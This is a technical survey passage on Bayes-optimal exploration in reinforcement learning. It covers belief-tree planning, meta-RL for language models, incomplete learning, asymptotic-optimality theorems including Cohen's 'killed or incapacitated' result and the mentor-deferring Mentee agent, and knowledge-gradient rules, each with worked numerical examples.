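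Exact planning can still work when the problem is small. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, use it to choose which practice question a language model should attempt next during training. Under GRPO, the training method, the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The planner, not the language model, does the Bayes-optimal exploration. It keeps a probability distribution over the model's success rate on each question and directs attempts where they are likely to produce a mix of successes and failures. The computation grows as B × N²ᴮ for B questions and N attempts, but the researchers do it only once, before training. With the same number of attempts, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH benchmark rose from 42.6% to 48.6%.

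An approach that needs less computation is to look only one step ahead and add an estimate of what the information is worth. In *Bayesian Q-learning*, Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) keep a probability distribution over each action's *Q-value*, which is the expected return from taking that action and acting well afterward. They use these distributions to compute a short-sighted estimate of each action's value of information, then use that estimate to balance exploring against exploiting.

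A simple rule of this kind plays action 2 if perfect information about it would be worth more over later rounds than the expected reward lost by playing it once. With γ = 0.9, the information is worth 0.45 at the start and the expected loss is 0.15, so the agent plays. After a loss, the figures are 0.17 and 0.21, so it stops, as does the exact plan. With γ = 0.99, the exact plan stops once losses outnumber wins by two, but the simple rule continues until they outnumber wins by three. It explores too much because one play provides much less than perfect information. The method in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* improves on the short-sighted approach by planning further ahead along selected branches.

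*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduces BAMCP, which searches the belief tree by simulation. At the start of each simulation, BAMCP draws one possible world from its posterior and runs the simulation in that world. It never updates the posterior during a simulation, which saves most of the computation.

The method still accounts for learning, because sorting the simulations into branches updates the belief about each action. Out of 1,000 simulations that begin with action 2, about 200 have a good action 2 and 800 a bad one. About 150 of the first group and 200 of the second start with a win. The share of simulations in the "win" branch with a good action 2 is therefore 150/350, or 0.43, which is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. The method converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. With a realistic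 number, it can miss a rare branch where exploring would have been worthwhile.

### Learning to explore from many tasks

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, designers train a network on many tasks so that it learns when exploring is worthwhile, instead of using a planner. In RL², introduced by Duan and colleagues in 2016, a network with memory plays several episodes of the same task before the task changes. Its weights stay fixed during those episodes, so it must store what it learns about the task in its memory. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward across these episodes. VariBAD (2020) adds a separate part that learns to represent the network's uncertainty about the task and passes this representation to the policy.

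A network that maximizes average return over tasks drawn from some distribution is Bayes-optimal for an agent whose prior is that distribution, because the average return is the expected return under that prior. *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-Optimal Agents* (Mikulik et al., 2020) tested this on prediction and bandit tasks where the optimal solution is computable. The trained networks behaved much like the optimal agents and had a similar internal structure, in that each could approximately simulate the other.

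Training may not reach the maximum. In ten-round versions of the known standard game, a network that tries action 2 first averages 5.004, compared with 5 for one that never tries it. The score of a single game varies by about 1.6 either way, so distinguishing this difference from noise would take far more than 100,000 games. Training is even harder on tasks that give almost no reward until the agent has explored well.

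In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked when an agent trained only to maximize reward will explore. They named three conditions: the same task must recur, the agent must have memory of earlier episodes, and training must credit early actions for later rewards. They then weakened each condition in turn.

Their agent was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict the value of each action. They tested it on a bandit with three actions and on Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each task lasted a random number of episodes, 30 on average in the main runs. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is play by an agent that already knows the task.

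| Condition | Three-action bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Task lasts 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Task lasts 1 episode on average | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 to 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| No credit for later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

On the bandit, Thompson sampling scored 0.614. Cutting the memory further, to 32 tokens, brought the bandit score down to −0.052.

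The first two conditions clearly matter for reward, but the scores are weaker evidence about exploration. If a task usually ends after one episode, even a perfect explorer has little chance to use what it finds, and Thompson sampling also fell to about the level of random play. The agent's visits to squares in Frozen Lake are better evidence, because they were widely spread at first and later concentrated on routes to the goal. The training data came from random play, so the agent didn't have to collect informative experience while learning.

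The last row of the table is surprising. With no credit for later episodes, an agent with accurate estimates should always pick the action that looks best now. In the known standard game, it would never try action 2. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their model's value estimates vary with the details of its recent history, roughly as if it were drawing them at random from a posterior. They call this *pseudo-Thompson sampling* and say they have no theory of it. If they are right, some of the exploration came from irregularities in the network rather than from any estimate of the information's value. The value of perfect information limits exploration that results from planning, but it isn't guaranteed to limit this other kind.

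### Language models that explore for later reward

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same ideas to a 4-billion-parameter language model, training it on up to three successive attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote a reflection that it could read on the next attempt. Training credited early actions for success in later attempts.

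In Minesweeper, the model succeeded on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best model with ordinary training. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1%. An online shopping task showed the same pattern. The Bellman equation predicts that when later attempts count, the agent will accept a worse first attempt if it learns enough from it. The model also improved across attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with nothing hidden, so some of what it learned must have been about its own mistakes rather than the environment. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against varied opponents.

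*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes-adaptive training to the reasoning within a single response. Suppose four answers to a problem are equally likely, and the model receives feedback on whether each one is right as it tries it. Committing to one answer in advance succeeds a quarter of the time, whereas moving on to another after each failure always succeeds eventually. The paper's training method, BARL, treats each candidate answer as a hypothesis about the world and gives it less weight when the rewards along the way don't match it.

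Across three models, BARL's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's. On the model analyzed most closely, BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens. How often a model reconsidered was only weakly related to how well it did. The modest gain in accuracy makes sense, because nobody tells the model during a real test whether an idea is right. It has to rely on judgment acquired in training, and the argument about the four answers leaves out that difficulty.

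Some Bayesian training of language models uses information gain instead of the value of information. The teacher in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) computes the expected information gain of each question the model could ask before a final decision. A fixed budget limits how many questions the model asks, but information gain alone doesn't distinguish facts that would change the decision from facts that wouldn't.

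*When Greedy Wins* (2025) examines language models trained on bandits, including some that learned to imitate UCB, a standard rule that adds an uncertainty bonus to each action's average reward. Several of these imitators earned more than UCB, but they could abandon an action too early after a few poor results. Abandoning an action early can be optimal, however. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent in the known standard game gives up on action 2 after a single loss and never finds out whether it was good.

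## What an agent that stops exploring never learns

In the known standard game with γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent abandons action 2 as soon as losses outnumber wins. If x is the chance that this ever happens to a good action 2, then x = 1/4 + 3/4 × x², because the agent either loses at once or wins and then has to lose that lead and fall behind, each with probability x. The solution is x = 1/3. So the agent gives up on a good action 2 one time in three, plays action 1 forever and never finds out that it is losing 1/4 per round. Economists call this *incomplete learning*, and it can happen even to an optimal agent.

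### Settling on the wrong action

The economist Michael Rothschild described the effect in his 1974 paper *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*. In his model, a shop chooses between prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each one. Even a shop that experiments optimally can settle permanently on the wrong price. The known standard game shows why. Let p be the agent's current probability that action 2 is good.

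1. Playing action 2 once costs 0.25 − 0.5p in expected reward. As p falls, this cost rises towards 0.25.
2. The possible benefit shrinks. Perfect information is worth 0.25p per later round, which adds up to 2.25p with γ = 0.9. Once p is below 1/11, nothing the agent could learn would repay another play.
3. Bad luck can push p below 1/11 even if action 2 is good. One loss at the start lowers it to 1/13.
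4. Action 1 provides no information about action 2, so p stays at 1/13 and the agent makes the same choice in every later round.

A more patient agent makes this mistake less often, because it has more later rounds in which to use what it learns.

| Discount factor γ | Gives up when losses lead by | Chance of abandoning a good action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1 in 243 |
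| 0.9999 | 7 | 1 in 2,187 |

The chance is above zero for every γ below 1. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) shows that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a general class of bandits where the Gittins index is optimal. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) covers problems beyond bandits. It proves that an agent's beliefs converge under general conditions, but not always to the truth, and that in some problems the optimal policy leaves the agent's learning incomplete.

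Step 4 depends most on the problem. Suppose action 1 paid off with probability 0.42 when action 2 is good and 0.52 when it is bad. Its average under the prior would still be 0.5, but playing it would slowly reveal whether action 2 is good, and an agent that had wrongly given up on action 2 would eventually return to it. In *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009) prove that the optimal policy finds the best action with probability 1 in bandits where one unknown number affects the average reward of every action. For example, a seller might know everything about demand except how steeply it falls as the price rises. Incomplete learning returns if they add an action with a known reward that is best for some values of the unknown number. They call such an action a *retirement option*, and action 1 in the original game is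 an example.

Deliberate exploration hardly matters in the long run when an agent learns enough from ordinary play. For any finite reward structure, *Greedy Algorithms for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the exact condition under which an agent that only exploits has regret that grows more slowly than time. When the condition holds, almost any other algorithm succeeds too.

An agent can be right to leave the best action undiscovered, because searching for it can lose more reward than finding it gains. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an example. With 100 unfamiliar actions, one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, while a familiar action gives 0.999. Over 100 rounds, an agent that sticks with the familiar action gives up 0.1 in total. Thompson sampling tries about 50 unfamiliar actions before it finds the right one, and gives up about 50. Francetich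 and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, compare six rules on a simplified problem and reach a similar conclusion. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds usually do best on long-run regret, but they can do badly for an agent that discounts future rewards.

### Optimal in the long run

Bandit problems never change and never trap the agent. To study agents without these guarantees, theorists use the class of all *computable environments*, meaning all worlds that a computer program could simulate. Some of these worlds change their rules after a million steps, and in some the agent can make mistakes that it can't undo.

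In an environment with traps, no agent can guarantee low regret from the start. In another of Leike's examples, one button leads to reward 1 forever and the other to reward 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whatever an agent does, there is a version of this world in which it misses out on a reward of 1 at every step forever.

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) therefore define two weaker standards. Let V* be the highest discounted return available from the agent's current position, and V the return its own policy will get from there. Both are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

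- An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap V* − V shrinks to zero over time in every environment in the class.
- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. Such an agent can make serious mistakes forever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both standards measure the agent from wherever it has ended up. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

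Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting, no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments. They start with a world where "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop playing long runs of "down". Their second world is identical, except that a long run of "down" after that point unlocks reward 1 forever. The agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both and never unlocks the higher reward.

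An agent that explores at random can avoid this problem, because there is always a chance it will explore again. Cohen and colleagues describe one such agent, Inq, which explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal with suitable discounting.

### Orseau's theorem

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of general intelligence. It is Bayes-optimal, and its prior gives some probability to every computable environment. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Leike restates the result for any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. For each such agent, there is an environment in which, after some point, it forever gets a return 1/2 lower than the best available.

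The proof starts with a world where a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 every time. The other action leads into a corridor that has no rewards and is so long that discounting makes anything beyond it nearly worthless.

1. A Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate as it follows that policy. If the agent kept entering the corridor, it would come to expect almost nothing from doing so.
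2. The agent gave this world some probability w at the start. The world is deterministic and always matches what the agent sees, so its probability never falls below w. The safe action is worth 1/2 there, so the agent always has a plan that it values at w/2 or more.
3. Eventually the agent would value entering the corridor at less than w/2. At that point it stops entering for good.
4. Now take a second world that is identical until the agent has stopped, after which the other action pays 1 every time. The agent has seen exactly the same things, so it keeps taking 1/2.

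Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. It is another case of incomplete learning, but in the bandit the agent had to be unlucky to fail. Here it can fail even if its evidence was accurate throughout, because the world changes after it stops checking.

Cohen and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible i, starting from 0. With γ = 0.9 and returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, playing action 0 forever has an expected return of 0.5. Trying action 1 at step 0, then staying with it if it gives a reward and switching to action 0 if it doesn't, has an expected return of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore early.

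But suppose a later try, at step 9, fails. The probability of "never" is now 11/12. However long the agent waits, one more try is worth at most 11/12 × 0.45 + 1/12 × 1, or about 0.496. This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again, which leaves a 1-in-12 chance that it will miss a permanent doubling of its reward.

Bayes-optimal agents do better in worlds where they can recover from mistakes. Leike cites a theorem of Hutter's for finite Markov decision processes in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent's prior covers only such worlds and its planning horizon keeps growing, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. This is because a full exploration takes a roughly fixed number of steps, which become a negligible part of the growing horizon. With a constant γ the horizon doesn't grow, and the guarantee fails.

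### Why trying everything is fatal

An agent could avoid Orseau's result by exploring more than the expected return justifies. But Cohen and colleagues' "killed or incapacitated" theorem shows that exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal is ruinous in a dangerous world. A world is dangerous in this sense if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation in which a fixed course of action would destroy it with at least some probability ε. The proof also assumes that the agent can't attain near-maximal reward forever, which they call the *No Heaven* assumption.

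The proof for strongly optimal agents has two parts. The first shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action, such as jumping off a cliff, only n times, even though it has endless opportunities.
2. Some other computable world matches the true one up to that point, but there the next jump brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent never makes that jump, so it can't tell the worlds apart and behaves the same in both. By the No Heaven assumption, its return stays below the maximum.
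4. In the other world, the agent therefore falls short of the best available return forever, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. It must keep jumping, without end.

The second part is simple probability. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives m attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses access to the danger altogether. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

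The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either destruction happens or it stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning opportunities for it no longer take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The theorem puts no limit on how long the destruction takes, so an agent could meet the standard and survive for longer than anyone cares about. The worlds in step 2 are also bizarre, since almost nobody thinks that the thousandth jump off a cliff might bring bliss. An asymptotically optimal agent still has to settle such questions. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

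Together, the two theorems rule out an agent that is sure to find the best behavior in every computable world and also survives, with its abilities intact, in a dangerous one. A Bayes-optimal agent gives up the guarantee of finding the best behavior, but that doesn't make it safe. If its prior makes a fatal action look worthwhile, it may try that action before it stops exploring. The theorems don't rule out an agent that manages both in a narrower class of worlds, such as one where every fatal action comes with a warning.

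### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a human. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task but must avoid disasters. Mentee starts with a prior over possible worlds and another over possible mentors. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn about both from letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it follows the policy with the highest expected return under its current beliefs.

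The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor shrinks to zero, and in the long run its expected return is at least as high as the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1 if Mentee's priors have finite entropy and include the true world and mentor, and if its discounting keeps its effective horizon bounded, as a constant γ does. The probability of deferring shrinks because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, and it would gain infinite information if it kept deferring with a probability above some fixed level.

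This limits the rate of deferral, not the total. The lemma behind it shows that certain components of the deferral probability, when raised to a power, have a finite expected sum. The power is two for the component that covers one step of mentoring. A probability of 1/t at step t would satisfy a condition like this, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent that deferred with those probabilities would call on the mentor an average of about 14 times in the first million steps, and its expected total would be infinite. Mentee may do better, but the proof doesn't establish that its expected number of deferrals is finite.

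Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that took away 30 reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, Inq, a third asymptotically optimal agent and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison shows the value of a mentor's knowledge, but it is hardly fair, since only Mentee had access to the mentor.

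Mentee has no guarantee of overall safety. Cohen and colleagues warn that it might generalize badly and destroy itself while acting on its own. Another concern is that Mentee can still explore without the mentor, because when it isn't deferring, its Bayes-optimal plan can include trying something unfamiliar for the sake of later reward.

Mentee also defers to learn facts that have no bearing on its task, which may waste some of the mentor's time. Matching the mentor is also a modest goal, because Mentee never learns about a valuable action if neither the mentor nor Mentee's own plans ever lead to it. Stronger guarantees are possible with stronger assumptions. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Kosoy on finite Markov decision processes that the agent can fully observe. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, Kosoy's agent has finite total regret and only takes actions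 it has seen the mentor take in the same state.

### Is Bayes-optimality the answer?

Cohen presented the theorem in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One reader asked why the paper concluded that artificial agents need "parenting", when the obvious lesson was to aim for Bayes-optimality instead. The paper calls it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

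Cohen replied that the simplest version of parenting already includes a Bayes-optimal agent. But Bayes-optimality alone does little to determine how much an agent will explore, which depends on its prior. Almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, and an extreme prior can block exploration from the start. Cohen accepted that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but saw no reason to think it would strike the right balance. If people can steer the agent towards situations where learning is less dangerous, they might as well.

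When task value guides exploration, the most an agent will give up to learn something depends on its own beliefs. An agent that wrongly thinks a fatal action is probably harmless may therefore try it.

Another reader objected that the theorem concerns agents that must perform well even if the laws of physics change tomorrow, whereas people know the laws won't change. Cohen answered that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that they face the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction under more realistic kinds of uncertainty. Slowing down research in a dangerous area of science would be one way to choose safety.

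A third reader wanted a guarantee weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be useful, without going back to maximizing expected utility. Cohen had no good answer beyond the theorem about matching a mentor. The reader tried to find one but kept returning to expected utility maximization, because requiring a strategy to do well across plausible worlds, weighted by their likelihood, amounts to the same thing.

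## The knowledge gradient and other one-step rules

Planning through every belief an agent might hold is too slow for most problems, so many programs plan only one observation ahead. They score an action by its immediate reward plus how much observing its result once would improve the next decision. That one-step improvement is the *knowledge gradient*. It takes little computation and has no curiosity weight to tune, but it misses information that becomes useful only after a second observation.

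### Searching first and earning later

The rule comes from problems in which testing and earning are separate. Suppose a laboratory can run N tests on a set of alloys and must then choose one to manufacture. Only the final choice matters. Let μ_b be the laboratory's current estimate of the strength of alloy b, and μ_b′ its estimate after the next test. The knowledge gradient of alloy a is

ν(a) = E[max_b μ_b′ | test a] − max_b μ_b

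which is the value of sample information for a single test. At each step, the laboratory computes ν for every alloy, tests the one with the highest ν and updates its estimates. When the tests run out, it manufactures the alloy with the highest estimate. Shanti Gupta and Klaus Miescke proposed this rule in 1996, and Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik developed its theory in 2008.

If beliefs and measurement errors follow normal distributions, ν has an exact formula. Let σ be the standard deviation of the belief about alloy a, and σ_W that of the measurement error. One test moves the estimate up or down by a random amount with standard deviation s = σ²/√(σ² + σ_W²). If the estimate is a distance d from the best of the other estimates, then

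ν = s · [φ(d/s) − (d/s) · Φ(−d/s)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Suppose an established alloy has a known strength of 10, while the estimate for a new one is 8 with σ = 2. If σ_W is also 2, then s is 1.41 and one test is worth 0.05 units of strength.

Wang and Powell (2016) list the proven results for this normal case in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*. The rule is optimal by definition when only one test remains. With two alternatives it is optimal for any number of tests, and with any number of alternatives it finds the best one as the number of tests tends to infinity. This last guarantee makes sense because a normally distributed measurement can be arbitrarily extreme. While an alternative is uncertain, one more test always has some chance of changing the choice, so ν stays above zero.

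### Earning while learning

In a bandit, each observation comes with a reward, and what the agent learns affects every later round. Edwards and colleagues describe the version of the rule for this case. The agent plays the action with the highest score:

score(a) = μ_a + H · ν(a)

H is the number of later rounds, weighted by any discounting. It is s − 1 if s rounds remain and there is no discounting, and γ/(1 − γ) if the game goes on forever with discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, H is 9. The score would be exactly right if the next observation were the last one the agent could learn from.

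In the known standard game, action 1 has a score of 0.5, because there is nothing to learn about it. Action 2 has a mean of 0.35. A loss would lower it, and a win would raise it only to 0.464, still below 0.5. Neither result would change the agent's next choice, so ν is zero and the score stays at 0.35 whatever H is. The agent therefore plays action 1 forever and loses 0.05 per round on average compared with an agent that knows the truth.

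A second win would have raised the mean to 0.596, so consider a plan that tries action 2 up to twice and stops after a first loss:

- The first try gives up 0.15 in expected reward.
- The second try happens only after a win, which has probability 0.35, and gives up another 0.036. This adds 0.0125, for a total cost of 0.1625.
- After two wins, the agent plays action 2 from then on. As with two free demonstrations, that is worth 0.0156 per later round on average.

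The plan is worthwhile once 11 rounds remain after the two tries. The full Bayes-optimal plan is worthwhile in a slightly shorter game, with ten rounds in total, because it can still abandon action 2 after those two wins.

Giving the agent one win on action 2 would fix the problem. The mean would then be 0.464, and another win would change the agent's choice. ν would therefore rise to 0.045, and the agent would try action 2 if at least one later round remained. The agent fails only because it doesn't consider what could follow the first win.

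A one-step agent in this game can explore too little but never too much. If trying action 2 once has the better score, the Bayes-optimal agent must also try it, since it could play action 2 once, stop learning and still come out ahead. The value of perfect information limits how much both agents explore, but the one-step agent here stops far below that limit.

### Why a little information may be worth nothing

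The one-step rule is less safe because information often doesn't have diminishing returns, so a later observation can be worth more than the first. Suppose the agent can consult one expert on action 2, who is right with probability q whether the action is good or bad. The agent starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the action is good, so a favorable opinion changes its choice only if q is above 0.8, and an expert who is right 75% of the time is worth nothing. Above 0.8, the expert's value per later round is 0.25 × (q − 0.8), which rises to the full 0.05 at q = 1.

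Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz made the general point in 1984. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000), the 1984 model appeared to be general, and the first tiny amount of information in it had no marginal value. Free information is never harmful under the usual assumptions, so unless it is useless in any amount, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) gives conditions for the same result in a more general setting.

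The alloy example has the same problem, even though ν is never exactly zero there. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 2, one test of the new alloy is worth about a hundred-millionth of a unit. Ten tests together are worth 0.013, and a hundred 0.12. A one-step agent would run no tests at any realistic fee per test.

Increasing returns also affect how an agent should divide its tests. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) finds that with many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to test them all equally. Suppose there are four copies of action 2, each independently good with probability 0.2, and the agent must allocate four free demonstrations in advance. One demonstration of each copy is worth nothing, because no single win can change the agent's choice. Four demonstrations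 of a single copy are worth 0.027 per later round. The best allocation is two demonstrations of each of two copies, which is worth 0.029 per later round and leaves the other two copies untested.

Whether returns increase depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. If an expert reveals the truth with probability p and otherwise says nothing, the value is 0.05p, and every increase in p is worth the same. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure makes returns diminish everywhere, while another, adversarial one almost never does. But an agent usually can't choose the increments in which it gets information. It gets one noisy observation at a time, and a single observation may well carry too little information to be worth anything.

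The knowledge gradient's strongest guarantee for a limited budget requires that testing an alternative never becomes more valuable after other tests. Under this condition, Wang and Powell prove that the rule achieves more than 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible expected result. But they then prove that the condition can fail for every prior with independent normal beliefs, which undermines the guarantee. They also study a weaker condition that averages over the test results instead of requiring diminishing returns after each one.

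### Choosing an action that is worse for earning and learning

One-step rules can also explore the wrong action. Edwards and colleagues call an action *dominated* if another action has a higher mean and less evidence behind it, and so offers a higher expected immediate reward and more to learn. For the bandits they study, the Gittins index never selects a dominated action, but the knowledge gradient sometimes does.

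Suppose a website has two ads, and the agent initially thinks each ad's click rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent has shown ad A once and ad B twice, and neither has been clicked. The estimated click rates are 1/3 for A and 1/4 for B, so B is dominated. The agent uses γ = 0.9, so H is 9.

1. If it shows A and gets a click, A remains the better choice. If it gets no click, A's estimate falls to 1/4 and ties with B's. The agent never has a reason to switch, so ν(A) is zero and A scores 0.33.
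2. If it shows B and gets a click, B's estimate rises to 2/5 and overtakes A's. This has probability 1/4 and improves the estimate by 1/15, so ν(B) is 1/60 and B scores 0.25 + 9/60 = 0.40.
3. The agent therefore shows B. Suppose it gets a click. By the same calculation, B now scores 0.40 and A scores 0.63, so the agent switches to A immediately after B's success.

An optimal agent in this kind of bandit never switches actions immediately after a success. The knowledge gradient makes mistakes because, when a success rate is low, one success raises the estimate much more than one failure lowers it. The rule assigns value to trying the apparently worse action because its estimate could rise a lot. Trying the apparently better action could change the decision only if its estimate fell.

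This mistake does not occur with Gaussian rewards, because the estimate is equally likely to move up or down by any given amount and a less familiar action always has the higher ν. The rule still misestimates how much more one action is worth exploring than another. For example, it can overexplore when two actions look similar, and it can abandon an action even though its Gittins index has just risen.

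Edwards and colleagues tested three repairs:

- *Non-dominated KG* forbids dominated actions and otherwise leaves the rule alone.
- *Positive KG* credits the action with the highest mean for the chance that its estimate rises, as the original rule already does for the others.
- *KG-index* scores each action by the fixed reward at which the agent would be indifferent between that reward and trying the action, if it had to decide for good after one observation. It is a one-step imitation of the Gittins index.

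In the advertising example, all three choose A. The KG-index is 0.458 for A and 0.354 for B.

The simulations drew the true reward rates from the agent's own prior, so they tested the rules and not the prior. With win-or-lose rewards, two actions and uniform priors, a rule that always played the action with the highest estimated mean earned between 0.64% and 1.77% less than the optimal reward as γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99. The knowledge gradient lost less, and Thompson sampling lost 1.3% to 4%. With ten actions, Thompson sampling lost 6% to 15%.

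The ranking changed when success rates were low, as they are in direct mail and web advertising. With γ = 0.98, the knowledge gradient eventually did worse than an agent that never deliberately explored. Non-dominated KG recovered much of the loss, positive KG recovered more, and KG-index did well throughout. When γ was close to 1, KG-index also did worse, because it plans for only one observation.

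With Gaussian rewards, one-step rules did best when a single observation was precise. They were weakest at moderate noise, where an agent needs several observations to learn much. At very high noise, learning took so long that a policy without exploration did well again. When observing one action also gave the agent information about others, a knowledge gradient that used these links when planning unexpectedly earned less than one that ignored them, although both used them when updating. Edwards and colleagues couldn't explain why.

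None of the three repairs helps in the known standard game. Neither action is dominated, since action 1 has the higher mean but the agent can learn only from action 2. Positive KG changes only how action 1 is scored, and that score stays at 0.5 because the action's estimate can't move. With γ = 0.9, the KG-index of action 2 is 0.437, which is below 0.5, whereas its Gittins index is 0.508. Its KG-index can't exceed 0.464, the mean after one win, however patient the agent is.

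### Looking past the first observation

Frazier and Powell address increasing returns with a rule called KG(*), which calculates the value of testing an alternative m times in a row, divides by m and uses the highest average over all m. For action 2, one play is worth nothing, two are worth 0.0156 per later round, or 0.0078 each, and four are worth 0.0067 each. KG(*) therefore values each play at 0.0078, and an agent that adds this to the mean in place of ν tries action 2 if at least 20 later rounds remain. This threshold is higher than necessary, because the calculation assumes that the agent will complete both plays even if the first is a loss. Information-directed sampling also handles this case, because it counts what an observation reveals about which action is best, even if the observation wouldn't change the next choice.

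An agent could also plan two or three observations ahead. Two steps are enough in the known standard game, but no fixed number is enough in general. If the prior chance that action 2 is good were 1% instead of 20%, the agent would need to see five straight wins to change its choice, so a program that looked four steps ahead would never try the action, even with a billion rounds to play. Each extra step also multiplies the number of branches to evaluate.

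*Expected improvement* makes the opposite approximation. It is a standard rule in *Bayesian optimization*, which searches for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as the design of an aircraft wing. A statistical model gives a mean and a standard deviation for the result at each untested setting. If f* is the best result so far, the expected improvement of setting x is

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − f*, 0)]

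Suppose f* is 10. A setting with mean 9 and standard deviation 1 has an expected improvement of 0.08, while one with mean 8 and standard deviation 3 has 0.45. The rule selects the less certain setting because it is more likely to exceed f* by a wide margin.

This formula assumes that one test reveals f(x) exactly, which is reasonable for a deterministic computer simulation. In the known standard game, the expected improvement of action 2 over action 1 is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, the same as the value of perfect information. Expected improvement stays above zero while action 2 might be good, so the agent doesn't ignore it. However, the agent can explore for too long, like any agent that values a single play as if it gave perfect information. Edwards and colleagues describe the knowledge gradient as a more detailed alternative to expected improvement, and conjecture that expected improvement avoids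 dominated actions.

In Wang and Powell's experiments, the knowledge gradient was competitive with other rules or significantly better, especially in the first few tests, but no rule was best on every class of problem. They conclude that a theoretical guarantee doesn't reliably predict which rule will do best on a given problem.

### Language models that ask before acting

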